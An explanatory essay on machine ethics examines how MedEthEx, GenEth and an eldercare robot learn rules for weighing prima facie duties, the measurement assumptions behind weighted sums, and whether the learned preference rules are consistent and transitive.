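Doubling the differentials of the chemotherapy case and adding those of the antibiotic case gives (0, 0, −1). Both cases must have a positive weighted sum, so this combination must too. Its weighted sum is −*a*, so *a*, the weight of autonomy, must be negative. The virus case then requires *b* to be less than *a*, and the facial growth case requires *b* to be more than half of *a*. If *a* is −1, for example, *b* has to be both below −1 and above −0.5, which is impossible. Every other negative value of *a* leads to the same contradiction, so no weights fit all four verdicts.

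If you rule out negative weights, which seems reasonable for duties, the first and third cases are enough to show that no weights fit the ethicists' judgments. In the chemotherapy case, a few months of life are at stake, and the ethicists favour trying again. In the antibiotic case, the religious patient's whole life is at stake, so the scores for harm and benefit double. The autonomy differential rises only from 2 to 3, because this refusal is fully autonomous. Any positive weights that favour trying again with the cancer patient must therefore favour it more strongly with the religious patient, but the ethicists favour accepting the religious patient's refusal.

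A program that learns its weights will keep adjusting them even though the task is impossible. Suppose it starts with weights of (1, 1, 1), goes through the four cases in order repeatedly, and applies the perceptron rule, adding the full differentials after each mistake or tie. In four rounds it makes nine corrections: two for the antibiotic case, two for the virus, four for the chemotherapy and one for the facial growth. After the fourth round the weights are (1, 1, 1) again, so the sequence repeats for ever.

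### Stretching the autonomy scale

The proof depends on MedEthEx's score of +2 for accepting a fully autonomous refusal. Suppose that score were +4. The order of the scores would stay the same, and so would the description that goes with each. But the antibiotic case's differentials would become (−4, −4, +5), and weights of 1.2 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.9 for autonomy would fit all four cases:

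| Case | Weighted sum with the new score |
|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | −4.8 − 4 + 9.5 = 0.7 |
| 2. Virus | 0 − 2 + 3.8 = 1.8 |
| 3. Chemotherapy | 2.4 + 2 − 3.8 = 0.6 |
| 4. Facial growth | 0 + 4 − 3.8 = 0.2 |

This calculation isn't in Anderson and colleagues' paper either. Any score above +3 would work, and a score of +6, with weights of 2, 1 and 1.9, even reproduces the verdicts of their learned rule on all 18 possible cases. So their remark about linear weights is correct for the scores they chose but too strong as a claim about the duties, because the problem came from combining fixed weights with evenly spaced scores.

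The ethicists were never asked to judge the spacing between scores, such as whether the step from a doubtful refusal to a fully autonomous one is as large as the step from some harm to severe harm. Anderson and colleagues' comments on the antibiotic case suggest that the first step is much larger, since they say that a health worker must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision even when she disagrees with it. A score of +4 or +6 comes closer to expressing that requirement than +2 does.

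The four verdicts do not determine the spacing between scores either. If the autonomy scale stays as it was and the other two shrink, so that severe harm and significant benefit score 1.4 instead of 2, weights of 0.25 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.2 for autonomy fit all four cases. A fully autonomous refusal then wins because dying of an infection counts as not much worse than dying of cancer a few months early, and because nonmaleficence weighs a quarter as much as beneficence. Ross would have rejected ranking nonmaleficence below beneficence, and most people would reject the comparison between the two deaths. The first repair is clearly better, but that judgment depends on a view about medicine and death that does not come from the verdicts.

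### What each rule assumes about measurement

Measurement theorists distinguish scales by which features of their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful, as with first, second and third place in a race. On an interval scale, the differences are meaningful too. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the difference between 20 and 30, though the zero point is arbitrary. Comparing a difference on one duty with a difference on another requires a common unit, which neither kind of scale provides by itself.

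Rules for comparing actions differ in what they require. Under dominance, an action is preferable if it is better on one duty and no worse on any other. Under strict priority, the duties are ranked, and the preferable action is the one that does better on the highest-ranked duty where the actions differ. Under a rule with bounds on differentials, an action is preferable if the difference between its score and the other action's reaches some minimum on every duty.

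| Rule | Scale needed for each duty | Needed across duties | Changes to the scores that leave the verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Ordinal | Nothing | Any change that keeps the order on each duty |
| Strict priority | Ordinal | A ranking of the duties | Any change that keeps the order on each duty |
| Bounds on differentials | Interval, or at least a ranking of gaps | No common unit | Moving the zero, or changing a duty's unit and its bounds together |
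| Weighted sum | Interval | A common unit, which the weights supply | Moving the zero, or changing a duty's unit and its weight together |

The rules with the weakest assumptions do badly on the four patients' cases. Dominance can't decide any of them, because at least two duties conflict in each. Strict priority always gives an answer, but it gets at least one case wrong whichever duty comes first. If autonomy comes first, the doctor wrongly accepts the refusals of chemotherapy and facial surgery. If nonmaleficence or beneficence comes first, she wrongly presses the religious patient to take his antibiotic.

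Bounds do better and don't need a common unit, but they still depend on how the scores are spaced. If a bound requires a gap of at least 2 on nonmaleficence, an action that scores +2 against another's 0 meets it, but an action that scores 0 against another's −1 does not. Relabeling −1 as −3 and −2 as −4 keeps the order of the scores but widens the second gap to 3, while the first stays at 2. No lower bound can then accept the first gap and reject the second. Because MedEthEx's autonomy scores produce gaps of only two sizes, a learned rule could still work after that scale was stretched if its bounds were simply adjusted. In a richer dilemma, adjusting the bounds might not be enough.

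Weighted sums make the strongest assumption, which is that duties can be measured in a common unit. Other systems assume the same of what they add up, such as planning programs that total the penalties for breaking rules. But a weighted sum gives an answer in every case except a tie.

Strict priority can look like a weighted sum with an enormous weight on the first duty. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* proposes that for health care the weights of moral principles should be "archimedean", which roughly means that enough of the other principles can outweigh any single one.

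The 2019 paper adds that in other settings one reason may cancel the force of another altogether, and a designer who still wants to use weights might need infinite ones. Large finite weights are enough when scores are whole numbers from −2 to +2. If the seven duties have weights of 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, 3,125 and 15,625, a single point on any duty outweighs the largest possible loss on all the lighter duties together. When scores have no upper limit, as when they count people or units of good, no finite weight is large enough to guarantee this.

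### Goods without an exchange rate, and trade-offs from choices

Ross believed in priorities of this kind among goods, though not among duties. Later in *The Right and the Good* he argues that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Both fall under beneficence, so the problem arises even within a single duty. If helping a boy become slightly more honest is worth 500 units and giving someone a pleasant afternoon is worth 1, then 501 pleasant afternoons are worth more than the boy's honesty. Ross would deny this whatever the two numbers were. His 1,000 units of good therefore cannot be a mixture of virtue and pleasure. Adding the two into a single score is incompatible with his view, but a program could keep separate scores for them under beneficence and compare actions on pleasure only when they tie on virtue.

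The complaint that duties have no common unit has a well-developed reply. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that nobody needs to have the unit beforehand. Their theory, conjoint measurement, derives numbers from a person's ranking of combinations. Suppose an ethicist judges that half-keeping a promise instead of breaking it would exactly make up for the loss of a certain benefit, and that keeping it fully instead of halfway would make up for the same loss. The two steps in fidelity are then equal to each other and to that benefit. Enough such judgements establish the sizes of the steps within each duty and a common unit for all the duties.

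Luce and Tukey proved that this works if the ranking meets certain conditions. The ranking of two levels of one duty must not depend on the level of the other duty. Trade-offs must be consistent, in a sense the theory defines precisely. It must be possible to offset a change on one duty with some change on the other, and no difference on one duty may be infinitely large compared with a difference on the other. The resulting scores are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

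Stretching the autonomy scale was a rough version of this method, because the numbers were chosen to fit the verdicts. It also shows that the method needs a lot of information, since two different sets of scores fitted the four patients and five whole-number levels rarely allow an exact balance. Ross's ranking of virtue over pleasure violates the last condition. The first condition is also open to dispute, because the philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued against the idea that each moral factor makes a separate contribution that can be added to the rest.

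The reply answers the claim that a common unit makes no sense, but it is a weaker answer to Ross. The ethicist has to judge the combinations before anyone can calculate a weight, so the weights summarise her perception of particular cases and cannot replace it. But one could test whether weights inferred from one set of her verdicts predict her verdicts in new cases. If they did, they would be the general rule that Ross could not see.

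### Estimating the weights of reasons

In 2024, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit returned to weighted sums in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. They attach weights to reasons, meaning facts that count for or against an action, whereas W.D. attached them to whole duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of Sarah, who has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, her promise outweighs her need for rest.

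In the model of Alcaraz and colleagues, other facts can change a reason's weight. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter removes it. For each option, the program adds up the final weights of the reasons for it and subtracts the weights of the reasons against it. It then permits whichever option has the highest total.

Their example concerns a slice of cake. You promised your mother that you would eat it (weight 2), and you would enjoy it (2). Your niece is hungry (3) and would enjoy it too (2), but she stole a toy earlier, which counts against rewarding her (3). Eating the cake totals 4, and giving it away totals 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which undercuts that reason. Your niece is also sorry about the toy, which attenuates the reason against her by 2. Eating the cake now totals 2 and giving it away totals 4, so you should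 give your niece the cake.

Alcaraz and colleagues find the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The algorithm keeps ten candidate sets of weights. Each weight starts at 2.5 and must stay between 0 and 5. A candidate's fitness is the number of training cases in which it permits exactly the right options. Fitter candidates are more likely to survive, some candidates swap weights, and a random change to a single weight adds variety. The best candidate after 100 generations is the estimate.

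They tested the method on artificial cases. For each run they generated a random network of reasons and modifiers with known weights, drew 500 cases from it, and calculated which of five options were permissible in each. They then hid the weights, trained the algorithm on 200 cases, and checked its predictions on the other 300. With 50 considerations in the network it was right about 90% of the time, and with 100 it stayed well above 80%.

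Four formulas for combining a reason with its modifiers gave similar results. The middle column below shows accuracy with 50 considerations when Alcaraz and colleagues used the same formula to generate the cases and to learn from them. The last column shows accuracy when they skipped the learning and gave every consideration a weight of 2.5.

| Formula for modifiers | Learned weights | Equal weights |
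|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| Multiplicative | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| First mixed formula | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Second mixed formula | 94.6% | 72.5% |

Equal weights do surprisingly well because much of the task is knowing which facts count for what, and which facts modify others. The algorithm started with that structure and had to learn only the weights. The researchers estimate that good weights contribute 30 to 40 percentage points. Their own figures suggest less, between 22 and 28 points, since the learned weights do not reach 100% either.

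The algorithm's accuracy on new cases stayed above 90% even when Alcaraz and colleagues gave each training case a 40% chance of having its correct answer replaced by a random one. They take this as a sign that the method suits real data, and as an advantage over GenEth, which cannot learn from contradictory verdicts until someone removes the contradictions. But random errors don't push the weights in any particular direction. If an ethicist consistently gave autonomy too much weight, the algorithm would learn that weight.

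A larger limitation is that the experiments used a weighted sum to generate every correct answer, so weights that fit were bound to exist. The experiments measure how well the algorithm recovers those weights, but they cannot show whether ethicists' verdicts have this form. Alcaraz and colleagues say they have not tested the framework on real-world data, and the four patients show that even a handful of real verdicts can be impossible to match with a particular set of scores.

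Their model could handle those four cases, however, because it does not force the facts onto an evenly spaced scale. Suitable weights would make the patient's refusal a reason of weight 1.9 for accepting it, with full autonomy as an amplifier that adds 2.9 to that weight. Among the reasons for trying again, some harm would weigh 1.2 and severe harm 2.4, while some benefit would weigh 1 and significant benefit 2. With the additive formula, accepting wins by 4.8 to 4.4 in the antibiotic case and by 1.9 to 1 in the virus case. Trying again wins by 2.2 to 1.9 for the cancer patient and by 2 to 1.9 for the man with the facial growth. These weights are the ones from the stretched autonomy scale, halved and slightly rounded. Treating full autonomy as an amplifier has the same effect as raising its score, but it also gives a reason for the increase, which is that a refusal counts for more when it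 is fully informed and free.

Streit developed the same approach in a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg. The thesis uses the weighing model to answer philosophical objections about the weights of reasons, then adds machine learning to make an artificial moral agent. More recently, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, have applied ideas about reasons to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Designers often combine moral and ordinary goals in a single reward function. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the best justification the resulting agent can give for a decision is that it maximised the reward. A sum of weighted reasons at least shows what counted on each side and by how much, so someone who rejects the verdict can say which weight is wrong.

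## Learning a comparison rule from ethicists' verdicts

Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces a set of logical rules, instead of weighted sums. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces it with a toy example. Alice and Bob are lego builders, and Claire and Dave are estate agents. Only Alice and Claire enjoy lego, and only Alice is happy. From these facts a program can infer the rule that lego builders who enjoy lego are happy, and then apply it to other people.

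Alice is a positive example and the other three are negative ones. A rule "covers" an example if it classifies that example as positive, and the aim is to find a rule that covers every positive example and no negative one. Usually many rules do this. For example, "Anyone called Alice is happy" fits the four people just as well. The program's choice depends on its inductive bias, the preferences and restrictions its designers built into the search. A top-down program starts with a rule that covers everything, then makes it stricter until it no longer covers the negative examples.

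Anderson and Anderson chose this technique for practical reasons. It can learn from a handful of cases, and cases on which ethicists agree are scarce. People can also read the resulting rules, whereas some statistical methods that handle equally complicated patterns give people almost no explanation of their results. They also considered decision trees, but found that a tree built from their driving cases covered fewer new cases and was harder to read. Others have since used the technique for similar purposes. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) describes a system for evaluating chatbots' behaviour that starts from general ethical guidelines, learns rules from annotated cases and keeps learning as new cases arrive.

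### How GenEth builds a rule

GenEth stores each training case as a list of differentials, which are the preferable action's scores minus the other action's. This list is a positive example. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and gives a negative example, so each verdict supplies both.

The rule consists of clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound for every duty. If Δ*d*₁ to Δ*d*ₙ are the differentials between two actions on *n* duties, the first action is preferable when, for at least one clause,

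Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁ and Δ*d*₂ ≥ *v*₂ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,

where *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are that clause's bounds. An action has to meet all the bounds of one clause, but it doesn't matter which clause.

In their 2013 paper, Anderson and Anderson use an example with a single duty, scored −1, 0 or +1. An ethicist prefers an action that satisfies the duty to one that violates it, so the differential is +2, or −2 with the actions swapped. GenEth starts with a lower bound of −2 on the differential, which makes every action preferable to every other. Raising the bound to −1 excludes the swapped case and keeps the original, so the program stops there. A rule requiring exactly +2 would also fit the example, but it would give no answer when one action satisfies the duty and the other doesn't involve it.

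A bound of −1 is too lax, though. It allows ties, where neither action is preferable, and even a differential of −1, where the action counted as preferable is the worse one. The Andersons point out the problem with ties and would fix it by adding ties as negative cases, which would raise the bound to 1. Until someone supplies such cases, they treat the rule's answers about untested cases as provisional.

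A rule covering several duties may need more than one clause. GenEth's driving examples concern a car that can take control from its driver. The first two examples involve the duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy, in that order.

In the first example, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (+1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (+1, −1, +1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so the positive case is (0, 0, +2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). GenEth starts with bounds of (−2, −2, −2), which cover both. Only autonomy distinguishes the two cases, so GenEth raises the autonomy bound to −1 to exclude the negative one. The rule is now a single clause, (−2, −2, −1).

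In the second example, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with no objects visible ahead, and the ethicist prefers that the car take control. The positive case is (0, +2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, +2). GenEth goes back to (−2, −2, −2) and starts again with all four cases.

1. To exclude the first negative case while still covering the first positive one, it must raise the autonomy bound to −1.
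2. To exclude the second negative case, it must also raise the lane bound to −1. The clause is now (−2, −1, −1).
3. This clause doesn't cover the drifting driver, because taking control is 2 points worse on autonomy. GenEth therefore adds a second clause, again starting at (−2, −2, −2).
4. The new clause must cover (0, +2, −2) but not (0, 0, −2). These differ only on staying in lane, so the lane bound has to rise to 1. The second clause is (−2, +1, −2).

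| Case | Differentials | Lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | Lane ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane: leave the driver alone | (0, 0, +2) | Covered | Not covered |
| The same, swapped | (0, 0, −2) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drifting: take control | (0, +2, −2) | Not covered | Covered |
| The same, swapped | (0, −2, +2) | Not covered | Not covered |

The rule fits both verdicts, but its second clause is much broader than they support. It makes an action preferable if it is at least one point better on staying in lane, however much worse it is at preventing collisions. Suppose a driver has pulled out to avoid an object, and the car could steer back into its lane and hit the object. Steering back could have differentials of (−2, +2, −2), which would make it preferable under the second clause. The first two cases don't rule this out because collisions made no difference in either. A later case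 adds a clause for preventing collisions, but the lane clause remains, so the two clauses can favour opposite actions.

### MedEthEx's four clauses

MedEthEx learned a rule of the same form from the four patients' cases. In the table, "any" means the bound has its lowest possible value, so the duty makes no difference to that clause.

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Source case |
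|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | ≥ 3 | Antibiotic |
| 2 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 | Virus |
| 3 | ≥ 1 | any | ≥ −2 | Chemotherapy |
| 4 | any | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 | Facial growth |

Only accepting a fully autonomous refusal gives an autonomy differential of 3, so under clause 1 the health worker always accepts such a refusal. Clause 2 favours accepting a less than fully autonomous refusal when no harm and at most some benefit is at stake. Clauses 3 and 4 favour trying again, but only when the refusal is less than fully autonomous, because trying again after a fully autonomous refusal has an autonomy differential of −3, which is below their bound of −2.

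Anderson and colleagues state the rule as saying that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if there is any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. They point out that four training cases were enough to produce an "ethically significant" rule that also decides the other 14 of the 18 possible cases, and they take this as support for their approach.

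The result is less impressive if you look at where the 14 answers come from. Assume that an action preferable in one case is also preferable in any case where every differential is at least as favourable to it. Anderson and colleagues call an inference of this kind "commonsense". If the health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient's life is at stake, she should also accept one when less is at stake. The verdict on the religious patient therefore settles all nine cases with fully autonomous refusals. The other nine look like this:

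| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | Accept (follows from virus) | Accept (virus) | Try again (facial growth) |
| **Some harm** | Try again (learner's bias) | Try again (chemotherapy) | Try again (follows from chemotherapy) |
| **Severe harm** | Try again (learner's bias) | Try again (follows from chemotherapy) | Try again (follows from chemotherapy) |

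The four verdicts and common sense settle 12 of the 14 remaining cases. The learner settles only the other two, in which treatment would prevent harm but bring no benefit. A drug for high blood pressure, for instance, might prevent a stroke without making the patient feel any better. The cancer patient stood both to suffer harm and to lose a benefit, so a more cautious rule could have extended the verdict in his case only to patients who would also benefit from treatment. MedEthEx left beneficence out of the clause because the clause excluded every negative case without it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards constraining as few duties as possible.

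This guess seems to have been good. In the 2013 dialogue about medication reminders, the first patient will be harmed if he doesn't take his medicine, the user enters no benefit, and the preferable action is to notify the overseer. GenEth recovered an equivalent rule in that dialogue, which Anderson and Anderson present as a first validation of the program. But the other two cases that produced the rule involve a small benefit and a large one, much like the virus and the facial growth, so GenEth worked from nearly the same verdicts. The recovery shows that a user can build the duties and scales in dialogue with GenEth instead of fixing them in advance, but it gives the rule little independent support.

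The learned rule also depends on the choice of training cases. Suppose the religious patient had refused only a drug that eased some symptoms, as the patient with the virus did. The health worker should presumably still accept his refusal, but this verdict would be much weaker evidence of how much weight autonomy carries. A learner with the same bias could then cover the chemotherapy case with a clause that required only a nonmaleficence differential of at least 1. That clause would favour pressing a patient to take a life-saving antibiotic even if his refusal was fully autonomous. The team had therefore already settled the most important question about autonomy when it chose a case where the patient would die.

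*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) argues that the main problem for moral machine learning in general is justifying the moral assumptions that make generalisation possible, rather than the difficulty of the computation. One such assumption in MedEthEx is that two patients with the same three differentials should get the same answer, whatever else is true of them.

### GenEth's driving rule

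The other four driving cases bring in two more duties: keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. A driver speeding to a hospital should be left alone. The car should take control when a driver is greatly exceeding the limit for no apparent reason, when he is about to hit a person, and when he brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. From all six cases, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if it meets at least one of these conditions:

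1. staying in lane ≥ 1
2. preventing collisions ≥ 1
3. preventing imminent harm ≥ 1
4. keeping within the speed limit ≥ 1, and preventing imminent harm ≥ −1
5. staying in lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, keeping within the speed limit ≥ −1, and preventing imminent harm ≥ −1

Anderson and Anderson paraphrase this as sensible priorities: staying in lane is important, drivers should avoid collisions and harm to people, and the car should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They add that a rule drawn from so few cases does not cover everything expected of such a car, and that more cases would probably refine it.

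More cases would help with speeding. The only driver whom the ethicist wanted to stop for speeding was greatly exceeding the limit. That case gave a differential of 4, but clause 4 requires a differential of only 1. If mild speeding scores −1 and taking control scores +1, the car takes over from a driver who is slightly above the limit. MedEthEx avoided this overreach because the virus case showed that a small benefit doesn't justify overriding someone's wishes. The six driving cases include no such example for speeding.

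Clause 2 is also unnecessary for fitting the verdicts, though a clause about collisions may well be a good idea. The only training case it covers is the one with the bale of hay, and clause 3 covers that too, because taking control is 4 points better at preventing harm to people. Without clause 2, the other four clauses would still cover all six positive cases and none of the negative ones. GenEth added it after the fourth case, when a clause about harm would have worked just as well.

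### The eldercare robot

The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute to control an eldercare robot with a learned rule. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes simulated and physical versions of the robot. The robot can take six actions: charge its battery, remind a patient to take medication, engage a patient who has been immobile, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to its position and wait for a task. The decision tree described earlier scores each action on seven duties. The robot then sorts the actions with the rule and performs the first one.

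Liao and colleagues list all ten clauses of the rule. Each number in a clause is the minimum differential required on the corresponding duty.

| Clause | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Minimise non-interaction | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | any | any | −2 | any | any | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | any | any | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
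| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | any | 1 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | any | 1 | −1 | any | any | −1 |

In effect, most clauses let one duty prevail as long as certain others don't suffer too much. Clause 7, for example, makes an action preferable to another if it is at least one point better at minimising harm, no worse at preventing immobility, at most one point worse at honouring commitments and at most two points worse at doing good. The clause places no condition on the other three duties.

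Consider the patient who has refused medication after a reminder. The robot is fully charged and hasn't yet warned him. Warning him scores +1 for minimising harm, −1 for doing good and −1 for respecting autonomy. It comes first for the following reasons:

- Notifying the overseer has the same scores as warning, except that it scores −2 for autonomy. Warning is therefore one point better on autonomy and equal on everything else, which meets clause 5.
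- Seeking a task scores −1 for minimising harm and +1 for doing good. Warning is two points better on harm and two points worse on doing good, the largest loss that clause 7 allows.
- Charging and warning do equally little good. Warning is two points better on harm and one point worse on both readiness and autonomy, so clause 7 favours it again.
- Engaging the patient and reminding him again are also two points worse than warning on harm, and they have no advantage that would stop clause 7 from applying.

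No clause favours any of these actions over warning. The full order is warn, notify, seek a task, charge, engage, remind.

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives an example of another situation, in which reminding the patient ranks first. Reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments, and all the other actions score −1. This two-point advantage meets clause 8 in every comparison, although charging is better for the robot's readiness and seeking a task does more good. Once the patient has refused, another reminder scores −1 for honouring commitments, and the same rule ranks it last.

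### Explaining a choice by clause and case

A learned rule can help explain a decision. Someone can identify the clause that made one action preferable to another, then trace that clause to the training case that produced it and the ethicists' verdict on that case. In their 2015 paper, Anderson and Anderson describe this tracing as justification by analogy, and GenEth displays a graph linking cases, duties and clauses. For example, if the car does not intervene when a driver is on his way to a hospital, the explanation under clause 3 is that stopping him might cause harm.

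The analogy can be weaker than it looks. If MedEthEx advises a doctor to try again with the patient who refuses the blood pressure drug, the relevant clause was learned from the cancer patient's case. Both patients would suffer harm, but the cancer patient would also lose a benefit, and the clause ignores that difference. The explanation should mention the difference because a doctor who disagreed might want to question it.

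A clause may also be the wrong explanation for a correct choice. Anderson and Anderson link the bale of hay to the clause about collisions, but taking control scores only one point better on preventing a collision and four points better on preventing harm to people, which seems the more important reason. An accurate explanation would have to mention both clauses. Their printed list of links also swaps the last two clauses, so it assigns the driver in the clear lane to the clause about speeding. This is a small slip, but records used to justify a system's choices need to be accurate.

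Liao and colleagues observe that the robot can't explain its choices, because much of the knowledge behind them is implicit. To make that knowledge explicit, they use assumption-based argumentation, a formal system in which arguments rest on assumptions that other arguments can attack. They apply it to the case of the refused medication.

1. For each action that satisfies at least one duty, there is an assumption that its ethical consequences are acceptable. If the assumption holds, the robot should perform the action. This gives four arguments, for charging, warning, notifying and seeking a task.
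2. Whenever a clause makes one action preferable to another, there is an argument against the less preferable action. For example, if warning has acceptable consequences and clause 7 holds, charging does not have acceptable consequences. There are six such arguments.
3. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat its attackers. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it stands. Warning in turn provides arguments that defeat charging, notifying and seeking a task.

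The explanation for not charging is that reducing harm by warning the patient matters more than keeping the battery ready, even though a warning intrudes on his autonomy. Doing good doesn't affect the comparison, because both actions score −1 on it. This explanation is easier to follow than two lists of seven numbers.

Liao and colleagues also use argumentation to check what the robot perceives. Suppose its sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. A low reading counts against a full one, but a full reading counts against a low one only if the battery is working normally. If another sensor reports that it is not, the argument for "fully charged" fails and the robot treats the battery as low. Charging then scores +2 for readiness instead of +1, but warning still comes first because clause 7 sets no limit on the loss of readiness.

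The argumentation system shows how the clauses lead to a choice, but it does not justify the clauses themselves. If the patient's daughter asks why harm should count for more than her father's autonomy, citing clause 7 only repeats the priority she is questioning. The answer would have to come from the ethicists' verdicts. Liao and colleagues leave formally representing the link between the rule and its source cases to future work.

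### Reflective equilibrium

Anderson and colleagues say that their method essentially adopts reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's approach of moving back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles until they fit together. They also think that MedEthEx's rule gives credence to this approach. Their method resembles Rawls's in that ethicists judge some cases, the program generalises from them, and it changes the rule if the rule gets a new case wrong. In GenEth, the user can also respond to a problem by widening a scale or adding a duty.

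For Rawls, however, principles can correct judgements as well as the other way round. If a principle explains most of our considered judgements and seems right in itself, we may have good reason to give up a judgement that conflicts with it. In the Andersons' programs, by contrast, the rule has to fit every training case, so a strange verdict changes the rule, however well it fitted the others. GenEth prompts the user to reconsider a verdict only in special circumstances, mainly when two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts.

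Suppose a tired ethicist decides that the doctor should accept a panicked refusal of the blood pressure drug, although the patient will probably have a severe stroke. In MedEthEx's scores, the differentials for accepting are (−4, 0, +2). No earlier case has the same scores, so MedEthEx reports no contradiction. The learner can fit the new verdict by requiring some benefit in clause 3 and adding a fifth clause, under which beneficence and autonomy differentials of at least −1 each are enough. The doctor would then try to persuade a panicked patient if the drug would prevent a stroke and make him a little more comfortable, but not if it would only prevent the stroke.

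Most people who noticed this would reconsider the new verdict. A program could apply the old rule to each new case before learning from it, and tell the ethicist when the rule's result conflicts with the verdict. The ethicist could then decide whether to change the rule or the verdict, which would bring the method closer to what Rawls had in mind.

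## Whether the learned rules put actions in a consistent order

The eldercare robot chooses what to do by sorting its six actions with a learned rule. Sorting works only if the rule's comparisons are transitive, meaning that if reminding the patient is preferable to charging, and charging is preferable to engaging him, then reminding him is also preferable to engaging him.

In 2006 Anderson and colleagues said they used inductive logic programming partly because the relationships between duties weren't clear, and they asked, "Are they transitive?" In 2013 Anderson and Anderson wrote that a learned rule divides actions into classes ordered by preference, and that this preference relation is transitive, so it can be used to sort a list of actions. In 2014 they wrote, slightly more carefully, that a rule "can be used to define" a transitive relation. In 2015 they added that the robot may choose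 any action in the top class, because all of them are equally preferable.

The claim is false for both the driving rule and the eldercare rule. The calculations below use the Andersons' published clauses and scores but do not appear in their papers.

### Two clauses that disagree

Suppose a driver is staying in lane and is about to hit a person. The car can take control, but only by swerving out of the lane.

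| Action | Preventing collisions | Staying in lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the driver in control | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Take control and swerve | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

Leaving the driver in control scores two points better than swerving on staying in lane. One clause of GenEth's driving rule requires only an advantage of at least one point on that duty, so leaving the driver in control is preferable to swerving. But swerving scores four points better on preventing harm, and another clause requires only an advantage of at least one point there, so swerving is also preferable to leaving the driver in control. Staying in lane never conflicted with a person's safety in the training cases. In the one case with a person ahead, the driver couldn't change lanes.

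Liao and colleagues later said that when two clauses clash like this, neither action is preferable and "there is no ethical justification to choose one over the other". This keeps the rule from contradicting itself, but the rule no longer gives the verdict that almost anyone would reach at once. Doing nothing is one of the two options here, so a car that acts only when it has a justification will let the driver hit the person. Having no verdict might be acceptable if the car could hand the problem to somebody else.

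The reply also gives up dominance. The last clause of the driving rule sets limits on the lane, autonomy, speed and harm to people, but none on collisions. Suppose two actions are alike except that one scores +2 for preventing collisions and the other scores −2. The collision clause accepts the better action, but the last clause accepts the worse one because it meets all four limits. On Liao and colleagues' reading, the car therefore has no ethical reason to avoid a serious crash, even when avoiding it would make nothing else worse.

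Such clashes are common under this rule. In every training case, taking control is two points worse for the driver's autonomy. With that gap fixed, the other four differentials can take 3,645 combinations of whole values within their scales. In 2,575 of these, or 71%, each action counts as preferable to the other. Many of the combinations would never occur on a road, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a real car would face a clash, but it does show that the six verdicts left most of these comparisons unsettled.

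An extra training case would only partly solve this problem. If an ethicist said that the car should swerve, GenEth would have to raise the lane clause's lower bound on harm. It raises bounds only as far as it must, so it could stop at −3, which excludes this case but still allows the clause to apply when an action scores three points worse on harm.

The other rules do better on the scores their designers published. MedEthEx's rule gives exactly one verdict in each of its 18 possible cases. The eldercare robot has three published tables of scores, two from Liao and colleagues and one from slides by Anderson and colleagues, which covers the moment when a reminder is due. Each table scores six actions, which form 15 pairs. In 44 of the 45 pairs across the three tables, exactly one action is preferable. The scores in the slides put all six actions in a complete order: remind, seek a task, charge,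 engage, warn, notify.

The exception occurs when the patient has refused medication and the robot's battery is low. Charging is then three points better than seeking a task on readiness and two points worse on doing good. Ranking charging above seeking a task just meets clause 9, and the reverse ranking just meets clause 4, so each action counts as preferable to the other. Liao and colleagues overlook this clash when they say that the same comparisons hold as when the battery was full. The clash does not affect the robot's choice in this case, because warning the patient is still preferable to both.

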